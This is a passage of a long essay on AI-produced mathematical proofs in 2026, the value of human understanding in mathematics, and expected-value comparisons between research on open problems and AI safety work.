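Mathematicians trust this result less than the later Riemann proof. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, relaying a BBC report from December, attributes this partly to claims that OpenAI relied on earlier work more than it disclosed. Those claims concern credit and don't show that the proof is wrong. ETV Bharat reported in November that many people found the result credible but that it still had no formal recognition. For now, the result is best described as a probable solution to the forced version.

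### Several hundred results in one release

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes claim. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that many came with Lean proofs and that OpenAI warned the others could contain errors. An AFP report in Vanguard the following week counted 719 previously unsolved problems, and Understanding AI later reported 706 results. Retractions may explain part of the difference, but one manuscript can also contain several results or only part of one.

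The number of results is a poor guide to their importance. At least one was a major advance on a famous problem. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the non-obvious zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. Mathematicians had long known that the real parts are less than 1, but couldn't rule out real parts arbitrarily close to 1. OpenAI's model produced a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", that all the real parts are below some fixed number smaller than 1. Alpöge, who works for a competitor of OpenAI, called the release "obviously the most significant moment in mathematical history".

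Hundreds of papers at once are also hard to assess. Lean can check the formal proofs but can't pick out the ones worth reading, and people have to check everything else. The Simons Foundation, a large American funder of mathematics, announced a $15 million programme that month, partly to pay for workshops where mathematicians assess AI results. OpenAI and Anthropic are helping to fund the programme.

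### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 78,498 primes below one million, and Gauss's method estimates about 78,627, which is about 129 too many (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error for primes up to x cannot grow much faster than the square root of x, which is 1,000 when x is one million.

In August Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis when asked to, but the attempt produced a new result on a related problem. Alpöge and another Anthropic mathematician, Ralph Furman, examined the result, and a colleague worked with Claude to turn it into a Lean proof. Howlett, in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*, called the progress significant but stressed that the hypothesis remained unproved. Anthropic said at the time that it did not expect Claude's methods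 to lead to a proof.

Three months later, on 20 November, Alpöge posted a four-page note and a Lean library of 17 million lines on his website. He had worked with an internal version of Claude. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, where objects much like polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's method uses calculus, which doesn't carry over to whole numbers because a number such as 7 has no useful derivative, as a polynomial does.

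Alpöge says he found a chain of mathematical transformations to replace the calculus, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Each extra link tightens the bound on the primes but also adds to the error, which grows with the square of the number of links. At the right length, the proof gives the square-root bound that the hypothesis requires.

Alpöge says the idea of adapting Stepanov's method was his, and he credits Claude with the crucial steps near the end. He admits he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his description of them, which he took from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". The Wall Street Journal reported that Claude was clearly not working autonomously and that Alpöge's years of preparation allowed him to steer it. He hasn't published his prompts or said how much computing he used, so outsiders can't divide the credit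 exactly or work out what the proof cost.

### How mathematicians checked the proof

Lean can confirm that an argument proves the statement at the top of a file, but not that the statement is really the Riemann hypothesis. Reviewers also had to check that the files contained no unfinished steps or extra assumptions, and Hindustan Times expected this to take weeks.

A day later, on 21 November, the Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports its main library of mathematics, announced "full confidence" in the proof. Two independent tools had confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the library's own statement of the hypothesis. The reviewers then ran the proof through several separate checking programs, according to Mint (2026). Two of these programs have formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect argument, which guards against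 a flaw in Lean itself. The reviewers used an inert copy of the proof so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

Their certificate covers the original Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge says the method also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the claim to a larger family of functions. The generalised version may matter more to working mathematicians, because large parts of number theory and some results in computing assume it. A proof would make all of those results unconditional.

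On 25 November a team at Anthropic released a 76,000-line version, less than half a percent of the original length. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* put the first version at 250,000 pages, but International Business Times reports that Alpöge apologised for that figure, saying it was a joke. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has written guides to the argument. By December no journal had published a complete account that people could read.

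A second claim was harder to check because, unlike the first, it came without Lean files. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford released a paper in which another mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, claimed to prove the hypothesis without any AI. Masullo said the paper was incomplete and that the announcement had prompted him to release it. Checking a paper like this normally takes months. Vakil soon reported that several people, with help from AI, had found possible problems in it, according to TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem*.

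The Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize for Alpöge's proof, and will consider it only once formal verification is complete. Its president, Bridson, called the result "an announcement of historic significance", so the delay isn't a sign that the institute doubts the proof.

### Attempts that failed

Companies choose which results to announce, so we can't infer from their successes how often AI succeeds. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős run is more useful because it also reports failures. Within a fixed budget, AI solved 2 of 68 open problems, or about 3%. A mathematician working on a similar problem could reasonably expect it to remain unsolved after one such run. She should be less confident that it will remain unsolved over the next few years, because a larger budget, a better model or a person with the right idea could change the result. For example, Claude's failure on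 the Riemann hypothesis in August was a poor predictor of what happened in November.

AI also does far better in some areas, such as graph theory, than in others, according to the mathematician Trefor Bazett, whom The Decoder cites. Mathematicians report that it helps greatly with everyday research questions. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London spent a day using GPT-5.5 Pro on routine work that would previously have taken him weeks. Timothy Gowers, who won a Fields Medal in 1998, twice spent considerable time on a problem that GPT-5.6 Pro then solved at its first attempt. These are anecdotes from people with striking experiences to report, so they may not be typical.

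AI did worse on research whose success was harder to define. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave similar results on one of the questions. Two projects are a very small sample, and companies have released stronger models since.

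The best-known claim of 2026 in biology was quickly disputed. On 23 September Anthropic said Claude had helped to discover a novel system of enzymes, which are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. A group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If so, Claude may have helped to interpret what people had already found. That is valuable, but it is much weaker evidence that AI can make biological discoveries without people.

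### Why mathematics moved first

A mathematician can throw away a wrong proof and lose almost nothing. If a computer can identify the wrong proofs, an AI system can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works, without anyone spending time on the rest.

For years the laborious part of using Lean was writing the formal proof. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, reports that when Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, wanted a Lean version of a theorem he had proved with Gowers and two others, it took a team of volunteers to fill in the details. A project to formalise the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer as numbers get larger, relied on software engineers with a few spare hours at the weekend, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Alpöge and Claude developed their 17 million lines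 between 6 October and 16 November.

Formal proofs are still harder to write in some subjects than in others. Computational Complexity suggests that they are much longer than the human versions in theoretical computer science, which would explain why Lean contains few theorems from that field.

Mathematics also needs no laboratory, but that can't be the whole explanation. Kirgis and colleagues set agents projects in computing, which needs no laboratory either, and the agents still fell short. The agents had no automatic test to check whether they had succeeded. This reading is tentative because it rests on only two cases, but it fits Hassabis's view that AI needs a clear measure of success.

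In physics, AI should be able to move quickly in working out what a theory implies, because that is often a matter of proof or calculation, as in mathematics. It has less of an advantage in finding out whether the theory is true. The Navier–Stokes result shows the difference. The equations treat a fluid as continuous, but real water is made of molecules, and no molecule can move infinitely fast. A proof that the equations break down under some conditions doesn't show what water does there, so people still need experiments to find out.

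Biology depends even more on experiments, and Amodei expects experiments to slow down even very powerful AI. So a biologist running a long experiment has much less reason than a number theorist to fear that AI will finish her work next month. The speed of the Riemann proof also doesn't justify expecting a malaria vaccine as quickly.

The results so far make one premise of the subsumption argument much more credible for a mathematician choosing between a conjecture and AI safety. AI can solve problems of the kind she works on, sometimes with a good deal of human help, and it may well solve hers before she does. The results are of very little help in judging whether safety work would be a better use of her time, because they all came before anyone could say whether the transition would go well. A number theorist who moved to AI safety in 2020 probably gave up very little chance of being the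 first to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but whether she did more good by moving depends on what she achieved in AI safety.

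## Is research valued for its answers or for human understanding?

Mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but none of them yet fully understands why. The subsumption argument assumes that AI's answers will reach people in a form they value. That premise is weaker for a mathematician who wants to see for herself why the primes behave as they do, and the prospect of more proofs that no one fully understands gives her no reason to stop working.

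### Thurston and the field he emptied

The classic defence of this view is *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) by William Thurston, an American geometer who had won a Fields Medal in 1982. He was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who wanted mathematicians to separate speculation from proof more clearly and had used some of his work as a cautionary example. Thurston thought they were judging progress by the wrong measure. He preferred to ask how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, and he counted theorems as only part of the answer.

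Thurston compared theorem-counting to what people do when they first get a computer, which is to print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they didn't really want the list. He explained the long argument over the four-colour theorem in the same way. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had used a massive computation to prove that four colours are enough for any map if neighbouring countries must differ. He thought that few people seriously doubted the result, and that critics were unhappy because they also wanted a proof that a person could understand.

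People can understand a single idea in many ways. Thurston listed seven ways to think about a derivative, including the slope of a curve, the speed of a moving object and what you see when you look at a graph through an ever stronger microscope. The differences between these pictures start to disappear, he warned, once someone translates them into formal definitions, and a Lean file contains only the formal version.

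Thurston's main example came from his own career. In the 1970s he quickly proved several dramatic theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers that fit together smoothly, rather like the pages of a closed book. One of the theorems states exactly when a space can have a foliation. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the subject because he was "cleaning it out". Some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. Graduate students stopped choosing it, and he soon moved on too.

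Thurston thought the study of foliations still had good questions left. *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) reports that he called for further work in the same paper that had supposedly ended the field. He especially wanted more geometrical methods. His own made the foliations hard to picture. Much later, G. Meigniez returned to Thurston's ideas and proved unexpected results about foliations in four or more dimensions.

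Thurston also blamed his papers for assuming background knowledge that few readers had, which made the key proofs very hard for newcomers to learn. He also thought he had failed to see that people wanted more than answers they could apply to further questions. They wanted to understand the subject for themselves, and they needed credit for theorems of their own.

When he later developed a new approach to three-dimensional spaces, he instead mailed notes to about 1,200 people, concentrated on explaining his ways of thinking, and was slow to publish theorems he already knew how to prove. Other mathematicians had room to find and publish their own proofs, and the subject flourished.

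This is only Thurston's account of two fields, and three-dimensional spaces may simply have been the richer subject. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn replied that someone of Thurston's extraordinary ability might understand enough through informal channels, but should be careful about assuming that others could. Even so, correct theorems plausibly arrived so fast in his first field that fewer people ended up understanding it. Colleagues could at least invite Thurston to a seminar to explain those theorems.

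### Answers without explanations

Solving problems used to serve the other goals of mathematics fairly well. Terence Tao's list of these goals includes developing new theories, understanding the world, training the next generation, sustaining a community and creating beautiful work. In an essay first posted on Tao's blog, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede discuss his list and argue that AI breaks the connection between solving problems and these goals. In October 2026 Tao claimed that optimising for problem-solving alone does harm.

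A university that hired people for solving hard problems usually got people who could also explain the solutions and teach students to find others. If it can now get solutions without hiring such people, trying to maximise solutions could leave it with fewer people who can explain them and teach students.

De Toffoli and Duede distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check step by step, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can grasp and use elsewhere. Until recently, nobody could construct a very complicated logical proof without first understanding some of the ideas behind it, but AI means that understanding is no longer guaranteed. De Toffoli and Duede call OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result an answer and say it isn't yet clear whether it is also a solution. The Lean proof gives certainty, but mathematicians still have to find out how much the accompanying manuscript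 explains.

A disagreement about how to use the word "solution" need not affect the mathematician's choice. How often AI's answers will be unintelligible matters more, and the record so far is mixed. Human researchers reused the main technique of OpenAI's May counterexample within a week. De Toffoli and Duede themselves expect future AI systems to produce proofs that are both formally certified and fully intelligible. They then rely on the claim that mathematics has goals besides solving problems, which is true but doesn't establish how much research each of those goals requires.

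Benjamin Collas's *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) goes further and calls theorems the "residue" of mathematical work. He argues that the real product is understanding, which each reader has to rebuild. In August OpenAI reported solving ten old problems, at a computing cost that Collas puts at roughly $2,000 each. He points out that this figure covers the successes but not the failed attempts. It also leaves out the years that people will spend reading the proofs, connecting them to other work and teaching them, and nobody has agreed to pay for that time.

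Collas regards Thurston's experience with foliations as a problem of speed that existed before AI and that AI makes much worse. If proofs arrive faster but people learn at the same rate, people will understand a smaller share of the results. He quotes a slide from Tao's public lecture at the July congress, in which Tao predicts a move from "proof scarcity" to "proof abundance" unless policies and culture change.

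Something similar had already happened in a smaller project. In early 2024 Sidharth Hariharan, then an exchange student, and Maryna Viazovska began translating into Lean her proof of the best way to pack spheres in eight dimensions. Volunteers joined them and welcomed help from AI companies. One of these, Math Inc., then used its AI agent to finish the formal proof without telling the team. Jeremy Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, explains why the team was upset. Nobody had doubted Viazovska's theorem, so a formal proof of it was worth very little on its own. The volunteers wanted to understand the theorem better and build a library for later projects, and they feared that nobody would clean up the AI's long-winded code once the company had declared the project done. Math Inc. has since shared the credit and promised to help revise the code. The project may turn out well,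 but it needed an agreement between the company and the volunteers as well as a correct proof.

### Doing science when AI is better at it

In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science. Their defence of human research therefore doesn't depend on things AI does badly. Many other defences do, so they become weaker as AI improves. Heidari and Mohseni imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains its answers. They argue that we should use those answers but also keep doing science, because one of its indispensable aims is "durable, collective human understanding".

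They call the understanding collective because it is spread across many people, so no one person has to grasp everything. It is durable if each generation teaches the next to explain scientific claims, challenge them and work without any particular AI system. They think this understanding is valuable for three reasons. It is an achievement worth having for itself, it lets people notice and correct mistakes, including the AI's, and a society that can't question what it relies on can't really decide its own future.

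These reasons don't all support the same research. The second reason applies strongly to work on a power grid or a vaccine, where an unnoticed mistake could kill people, but much less to a theorem about prime numbers that a computer has already checked in several ways. Heidari and Mohseni also concede that it would matter less if people had solved alignment and could verify that they had. A number theorist who expects that to happen has to rely mainly on the other two reasons.

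The obvious objection is that if AI working alone could cure a disease years sooner, insisting that people lead the research would let patients die. Heidari and Mohseni reply that doctors can use a treatment before anyone understands it, if it works in trials. Doctors used general anaesthesia this way for more than a century, and they still use lithium this way. The record would list such a treatment as "verified" but not yet "understood", and funders would pay people to work out why it works, starting with findings where a mistake would do the most harm.

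Heidari and Mohseni would allow research to skip understanding when speed matters enough, but only under strict conditions. The stakes must be exceptional, those affected or their representatives must decide democratically, and researchers must disclose the decision and later give priority to understanding the result. Heidari and Mohseni admit that some cost remains, because money spent explaining a treatment that works can't be spent finding the next one.

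This is a reasonable compromise for medicine, but accepting it means dropping the claim that an answer is worth little until people understand it. A patient gets most of the benefit of a cure without knowing how it works. The argument from understanding is therefore strongest in pure mathematics, where people often have no other use for the answer and where AI has also made its fastest progress.

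### Does understanding have to be unaided?

Häggström had already asked in 2014 why people should have to reach understanding unaided. Nobody applies that standard now. Mathematicians learn almost everything they know from teachers, books and colleagues. Collas himself writes that nearly everything a person will ever understand was discovered by someone else, and that this "has never once made the understanding less ours". If a student can fully understand a theorem that Gauss proved, she can fully understand one that Claude proved, at least if someone or something explains it well.

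AI can help explain mathematics. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Matt Baker (2026) reports using it both to prove new theorems and to understand mathematical ideas that interest him. Collas expects a doctoral student to be able to test an intuition in an afternoon instead of spending months on it. Finding out that you have asked the wrong question used to be one of the slowest lessons in a mathematical education, and he thinks it now takes very little time.

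The best reply to Häggström is that people may need to struggle with problems to learn. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people who used AI assistance while learning a new programming library later understood it less well, were worse at finding errors, and had saved no significant time. Collas argues that mathematicians learn which questions and definitions are promising by investigating some themselves, so people who only rated a machine's ideas would gradually get worse at rating them. If that is right, students should solve many problems without help, but those problems don't have to be open ones. A student can also learn by proving a theorem that others have already proved.

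Being first may still be special. Collas distinguishes between priority, which is being first in the world's records, and the "journey" from confusion to understanding. He thinks AI will make priority rarer but leave the journey intact. A mathematician who has spent ten years hoping to see something nobody has ever seen might disagree, and her loss would be real, though it would mainly affect her.

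Häggström's other question was whether taxpayers should fund something that mainly mathematicians enjoy. Mathematicians' own remarks sometimes make that funding harder to defend. Michael Harris, in *Knowledge Collapse*, recalls that when Stefaan Vaes received a prize from the Queen of Belgium, he told her that mathematicians do mathematics because they like it. Pierre Deligne, another prizewinner, said he chose the career when he learned that he could earn a living by playing. Avigad warns his colleagues not to rely on enjoyment as a defence. People still watch chess players even though computers beat them, but schools don't make every child play chess for thirteen years. Music and art are a better comparison, and they struggle for money too.

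Harris also notes in Boston Review that nine in ten of his department's proposals that year to the National Science Foundation, a US government funder, used the word "understand" in their summaries. Taxpayers fund the agency, so they might fairly ask whose understanding the research would improve.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak gives her a better answer in Windows on Theory's *Math after AI*. Like Bo, the reader who commented on Häggström's post, he thinks it is very hard to foresee which research will prove useful. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy saw no military use for number theory or relativity, which people now rely on for cryptography and satellite navigation. Perhaps AI systems could follow their own curiosity and produce the same benefits, but the benefits of basic science take so long to appear that we couldn't soon tell whether this had worked. Barak also thinks people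 will need more education to stay in control of their future as AI becomes more powerful.

These are good reasons to keep funding some human mathematics, especially teaching. They don't determine how much to fund, and they don't apply particularly to famous conjectures. Most of the public benefits come from many people being able to reason mathematically, and one more person working at the frontier of the subject adds little to them.

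### The library of every proof

The mathematician Daniel Litt imagines a library of every possible proof, generated by superintelligent AI systems. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes his picture as speculative but optimistic. In it, mathematicians set to work at once, because they still have to find the proofs worth reading and make sense of them. Litt expects to do the best work of his life within five years because of the new tools. Many of the mathematicians Understanding AI interviewed at the July congress were also optimistic about their own work, at least in the near future.

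If AI supplies an answer and people study it afterwards, they have both the answer and the understanding. This restores much of the strength of the subsumption argument. Anyone who values human understanding then has a reason to keep mathematicians, but no reason to insist that they prove each theorem before AI does.

Some proofs might be too long for a person to read. Bachman, in *The Leiden Declaration*, imagines that the shortest proof of a result like the Riemann hypothesis has 10 billion lines. At one line a second, day and night, a reader would need more than 300 years. His example has turned out better than he feared, because Anthropic soon cut Alpöge's proof to a tiny fraction of its original length. A shorter proof isn't always easier to understand, though, and some other theorem may have no short proof. If it has none, a human mathematician couldn't have found one either, even by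 starting before the AI.

Barak is confident that people can keep up with AI's discoveries in most cases. Our brains are much like those of our cave-dwelling ancestors, yet universities teach undergraduates quantum mechanics, because earlier scientists found concepts that compress centuries of work. He expects AI to compress its own discoveries in the same way, though people may not always follow every step. The mathematician David Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, is more worried. He expects formal mathematics to split into a layer that people understand and a layer of "Mathslop" that is correct but that no human has ever understood. A LessWrong commenter on the essay thought the second layer wouldn't last. The commenter argued that if superhuman AI exists and people are still alive, they could ask the AI to make its results as intelligible as human minds allow.

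### Racing the machine or explaining its proofs

Earlier understanding can be valued in the same way as an earlier answer. Suppose again that the mathematician would prove her conjecture in 2030 and AI would prove it in 2032. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that her colleagues would need one year to absorb her proof but five to absorb the AI's. Her proof would then let them understand the theorem in 2031 instead of 2037, a gain of six years, although they would have the answer only two years earlier.

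That is a real gain, but it doesn't settle how she should spend her time. If the conjecture would take her four years, she could explain two machine proofs in that time instead. If each explanation brought understanding forward by four years, the total gain would be eight years, for theorems of similar importance. With slightly different numbers, working on the conjecture would be the better choice. But explaining is less risky because the proofs already exist, and one of them proves the most famous conjecture in mathematics.

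So a mathematician who cares most about human understanding may have good reason to stop trying to solve problems before AI does and instead become an expositor, a teacher or an author of libraries. Thurston made a similar choice about three-dimensional spaces. Universities and funders would have to reward the work, since a young researcher can't easily build a career on explaining other people's theorems, let alone a machine's. If Collas is right that judgement fades without practice, mathematics as a whole would also need some people to keep working on open problems, but that doesn't show that any particular researcher should spend her career trying to be the first to solve a famous one.

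It also gives her no reason to ignore the transition. Litt's readers need to be alive, with time to study and someone to teach them. Human understanding could also fade in a safe and prosperous world, if people relied on Heidari and Mohseni's oracle and saw no point in learning what they could get from it. Barak hopes for a flourishing society that values curiosity, and writes that he doesn't want to be part of an AI revolution with no room for human scientists, mathematicians or artists. For someone who shares that hope, a good transition needs both AI systems that do no harm and schools and universities where people still learn to prove things.

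## How do the stakes compare?

To compare a theorem or a cure with a better chance of a good future, we have to measure both in the same units. Nobody has reliable figures for either, so the example below uses invented ones to illustrate which quantities the answer depends on.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose a result is worth 1 unit for every year that people have it. A researcher could reach it in year 5, and without her, people would wait until year 20. On Bostrom's account of discovery, she adds 15 units. Now suppose there is a 60% chance that AI would otherwise have solved the problem in year 8. Her expected gain falls to 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 15 = 7.8 units.

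She could work on AI safety instead. If a good future is worth V units more than the alternative, her safety work breaks even when it raises the chance of that future by 7.8/V. That is 0.78 percentage points if V is 1,000, and about 0.0008 percentage points if V is 1,000,000.

Safety work can also backfire, for instance by making a dangerous system easier to sell. If it has a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of doing equal harm, its average effect is a fifth as large. The required shift is then five times larger, or 3.9 points for the smaller V and about 0.004 points for the larger one.

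V also depends on the unit. If a unit is the value of knowing one theorem about prime numbers for a year, V = 1,000 means that a good future for everyone is worth no more than knowing that theorem for a thousand years, which hardly any mathematician believes. If a unit is 100,000 lives saved, V = 1,000 means 100 million lives saved, and the comparison becomes much closer.

The example favors the open problem because it assumes that the researcher will succeed. If she has one chance in ten, her expected gain falls to 0.78 units, and every break-even figure also falls by a factor of ten. Many people who work on famous conjectures have worse odds.

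### Ten million years of delay for one percentage point

The largest values of V come from counting everyone who might ever live. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) started with the roughly 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. If an advanced civilisation could support ten billion people around each star, 10²³ people could live there at once. More than ten trillion potential lives would be lost for every second of delay in settling those stars. If minds could run on computers, he estimated the loss at about 10²⁹ lives per second.

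Bostrom concluded from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speeding up progress, even though the argument seems to favour solving every useful scientific problem as soon as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas we could speed up or delay their settlement only by years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years to someone who counts all future lives equally.

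The alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned the long-run value of progress on other grounds in his 2014 essay *On Progress and Prosperity*. He thinks material progress has to stop long before human society does. He cites the economist Robin Hanson's calculation that if growth continued at 1% of its current rate for 1% of the sun's remaining life, each atom in the galaxy would have to be worth about 10¹⁴⁰ times as much as all of modern society. Since that is absurd, growth must eventually slow almost to nothing.

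Suppose it does so after 2,000 years, and extra research today brings that date forward by ten years. People are somewhat better off in the meantime, but after those 2,000 years, the histories with and without the extra research look alike.

Reaching the highest level ten years early gives people ten extra years at that level, provided faster progress doesn't also bring the end of civilisation forward by ten years. Those years could be worth an enormous amount if civilisation has spread across the galaxy by then, as Bostrom's own estimate of the value lost through delay implies. But the gain is still tiny compared with the loss of the whole future.

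### Why V may be much smaller

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks that many estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are inflated. In *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024), he argues that people confuse the risk in one period with the total risk over the whole future. To have even a 1% chance of lasting a billion years, or ten million centuries, humanity would have to keep the risk of extinction in each century to about one in two million, which nobody can achieve by working on AI safety for a decade.

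He also points out that someone who prevents one catastrophe leaves people exposed to the next. His earlier paper *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) contains a simple model of this. Suppose every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk of extinction, say 20%. If people survive this century, they can expect four more on average, or five in all. Removing all of this century's risk therefore gains 20% of five centuries, which is one century. The gain is the same for any level of risk, because when the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove but the expected future is shorter.

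The result is very different if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk drops to 0.1% per century after this one. If humanity survives this century, it can then expect to last about a thousand more, so removing a 20% risk now adds about 200 expected centuries. People who accept very large values of V usually believe something like this. Bostrom, for example, expects that aligned superintelligence could help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons. Thorstad is sceptical that the danger will fall so far. History can't settle the matter, since nobody has lived in a world with superintelligence.

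Even Thorstad's one century is worth far more than an early proof of a theorem, because it contains the lives of billions of people. His argument supports the case for malaria research much more strongly, since its results are also measured in lives.

Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, raised a different problem in *Cluelessness* (2016). Almost anything we do has long-run effects that we can't foresee. If you delay a stranger for a moment, you may change which child she later conceives, and that child's descendants may do great good or harm. Greaves thinks we can ignore such effects when we have no more reason to expect good than harm. The hard cases are those where we have reasons to expect good effects and reasons to expect bad ones, but no idea how to weigh them. Her example is a donation to distribute bed nets against malaria, which saves lives but also changes the size of later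 populations in ways that could be good or bad.

Safety work looks like one of the hard cases. The chance of harm was 40% in the worked example, but the researcher may have no good reason to prefer that figure to 55%. At 55%, the expected effect of her work is negative, and a larger V makes it more negative. Even then, cluelessness favours open problems only if she decides to count just the effects she can estimate, because a vaccine or a new material also has long-run effects that nobody can foresee.

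*A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2019) sets out research questions about the long run. One is the "sign" of the value of humanity's continued existence, meaning whether it would be good or bad overall. If humanity could survive into a bad future, preventing extinction is worth less than V, the value of a good future.

Very large values of V also have implications that few people accept. Shulman and Thornley point out in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that the argument from future generations would require the present generation to make extreme sacrifices for small reductions in existential risk. Democratic governments can't base policy on that argument, but Shulman and Thornley argue that they don't need to, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes.

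### What people alive today would accept and pay

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones models this trade-off by asking how long a society should run an AI that makes it richer but might kill everyone. In his main example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. Society can switch the AI off at any time, after which the risk ends and consumption stays at the level it has reached.

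One more year with the AI adds 10% to consumption in every later year but reduces expected future life by 1%. Continuing is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. Jones puts the ratio at about six in the United States today. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they gain less from buying more and have more to lose by dying.

The best stopping time depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, society should stop after 40 years. By then consumption has risen about 55-fold, but society has run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, society should stop after four or five years, having run a risk of about 4%. Economists disagree about which assumption is closer to the truth.

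A society would tolerate much more risk if AI also saved lives, as Bostrom notes in his summary of Jones's paper. Extra consumption loses value as people get richer, but an AI that cures diseases gives them more years of life, which is also what extinction would take away. In a commentary on *The AI Dilemma*, Houlden (2024) changes the model to let society pause the AI to work on safety and to let the economy grow without it. Both changes weaken the case for accepting high risks, since the alternative to running the AI is no longer stagnation.

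In a second model, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) considers the cost of safety. According to an article by Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones has two kinds of catastrophe in mind: someone might use AI to make a virus that kills everyone, or the AI itself might wipe people out, perhaps without malice.

Jones begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's economic output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. Spread over twenty years, that amount could justify spending about 5% of output annually, if the spending reduces the risk effectively enough. In most of the scenarios Jones considered, spending at least 1% of output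 a year was justified even without counting benefits to future generations.

One per cent of American output is about $300 billion a year, far more than anyone now spends on AI safety. How much spending is justified depends heavily on the assumptions. *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, by the investment writer Klement, reports some of Jones's alternative estimates: 8.3% of output with half the baseline risk, 5.9% if safety spending removes a fifth of the risk instead of half, and 29.5% if future generations count. Even the lowest estimate assumes that money can buy a substantial reduction in risk, which nobody has yet shown at anything close to this scale.

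### What ordinary research returns

The figures for scientific research are also impressive. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, by Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers (2022), estimates how much society gains from research. (Benjamin Jones is a different economist from Charles Jones.) Jones and Summers imagine a country that stops all research for a year and so permanently loses a year's growth. If research produces growth of 1.8% a year, and people discount the future at 5% a year, that loss is worth 1.8/5, or 36%, of a year's income. If research costs 2.7% of income, each dollar spent on it returns about $13.

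Jones and Summers then allow for complications, such as the delay before discoveries spread and the investment needed to use them, and still find that benefits are many times larger than costs. ITIF, an American think tank that promotes innovation, gives their figure as $5 in benefits for each dollar of costs in its *Fact of the Week* (2021).

These averages cover all research and development, including companies' improvements to existing products, and most of it has nothing to do with famous problems. A funder deciding whether to pay for another attempt on a conjecture can't learn from them what that attempt would add.

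Still, it gives safety spending a standard to meet. If each of about 340 million Americans would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk, one percentage point of risk is worth $34 trillion to them. A billion dollars of ordinary research returns $5 billion on the lower estimate. To match that, a billion dollars of safety work would have to reduce the risk by only about 0.00015 percentage points, or about 0.0004 points on the higher estimate of $13 per dollar. This calculation leaves out people in other countries and future generations. A funder who prefers ordinary research on financial grounds therefore has to believe either that the risk is extremely small or that extra safety spending does almost nothing to reduce it.

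Research can also increase the risks people face. On the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, the economist Matt Clancy imagines reforms that make science 10% faster, putting it a year ahead after ten years. If scientists were going to discover a cheap form of genetic engineering that anyone could use with parts bought online, they would discover that a year earlier too.

Clancy's model weighs these effects by adding up the benefits of science to health and income and subtracting the expected harm from new biological capabilities (*Report on the desirability of science given new biotech*). *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy, 2023) finds that the returns are strongly positive if we set aside the risk that science helps to end civilisation. Once we include that risk, the answer depends on disputed estimates of its size. This is mainly a warning to people who want to speed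 up science in general, since work on some problems, such as a proof about prime numbers, is unlikely to help anyone make a virus. It is also a reason to choose scientific problems individually, because a vaccine and a method for making viruses more infectious may both count as progress in biology.

### Patients who cannot wait for advanced AI

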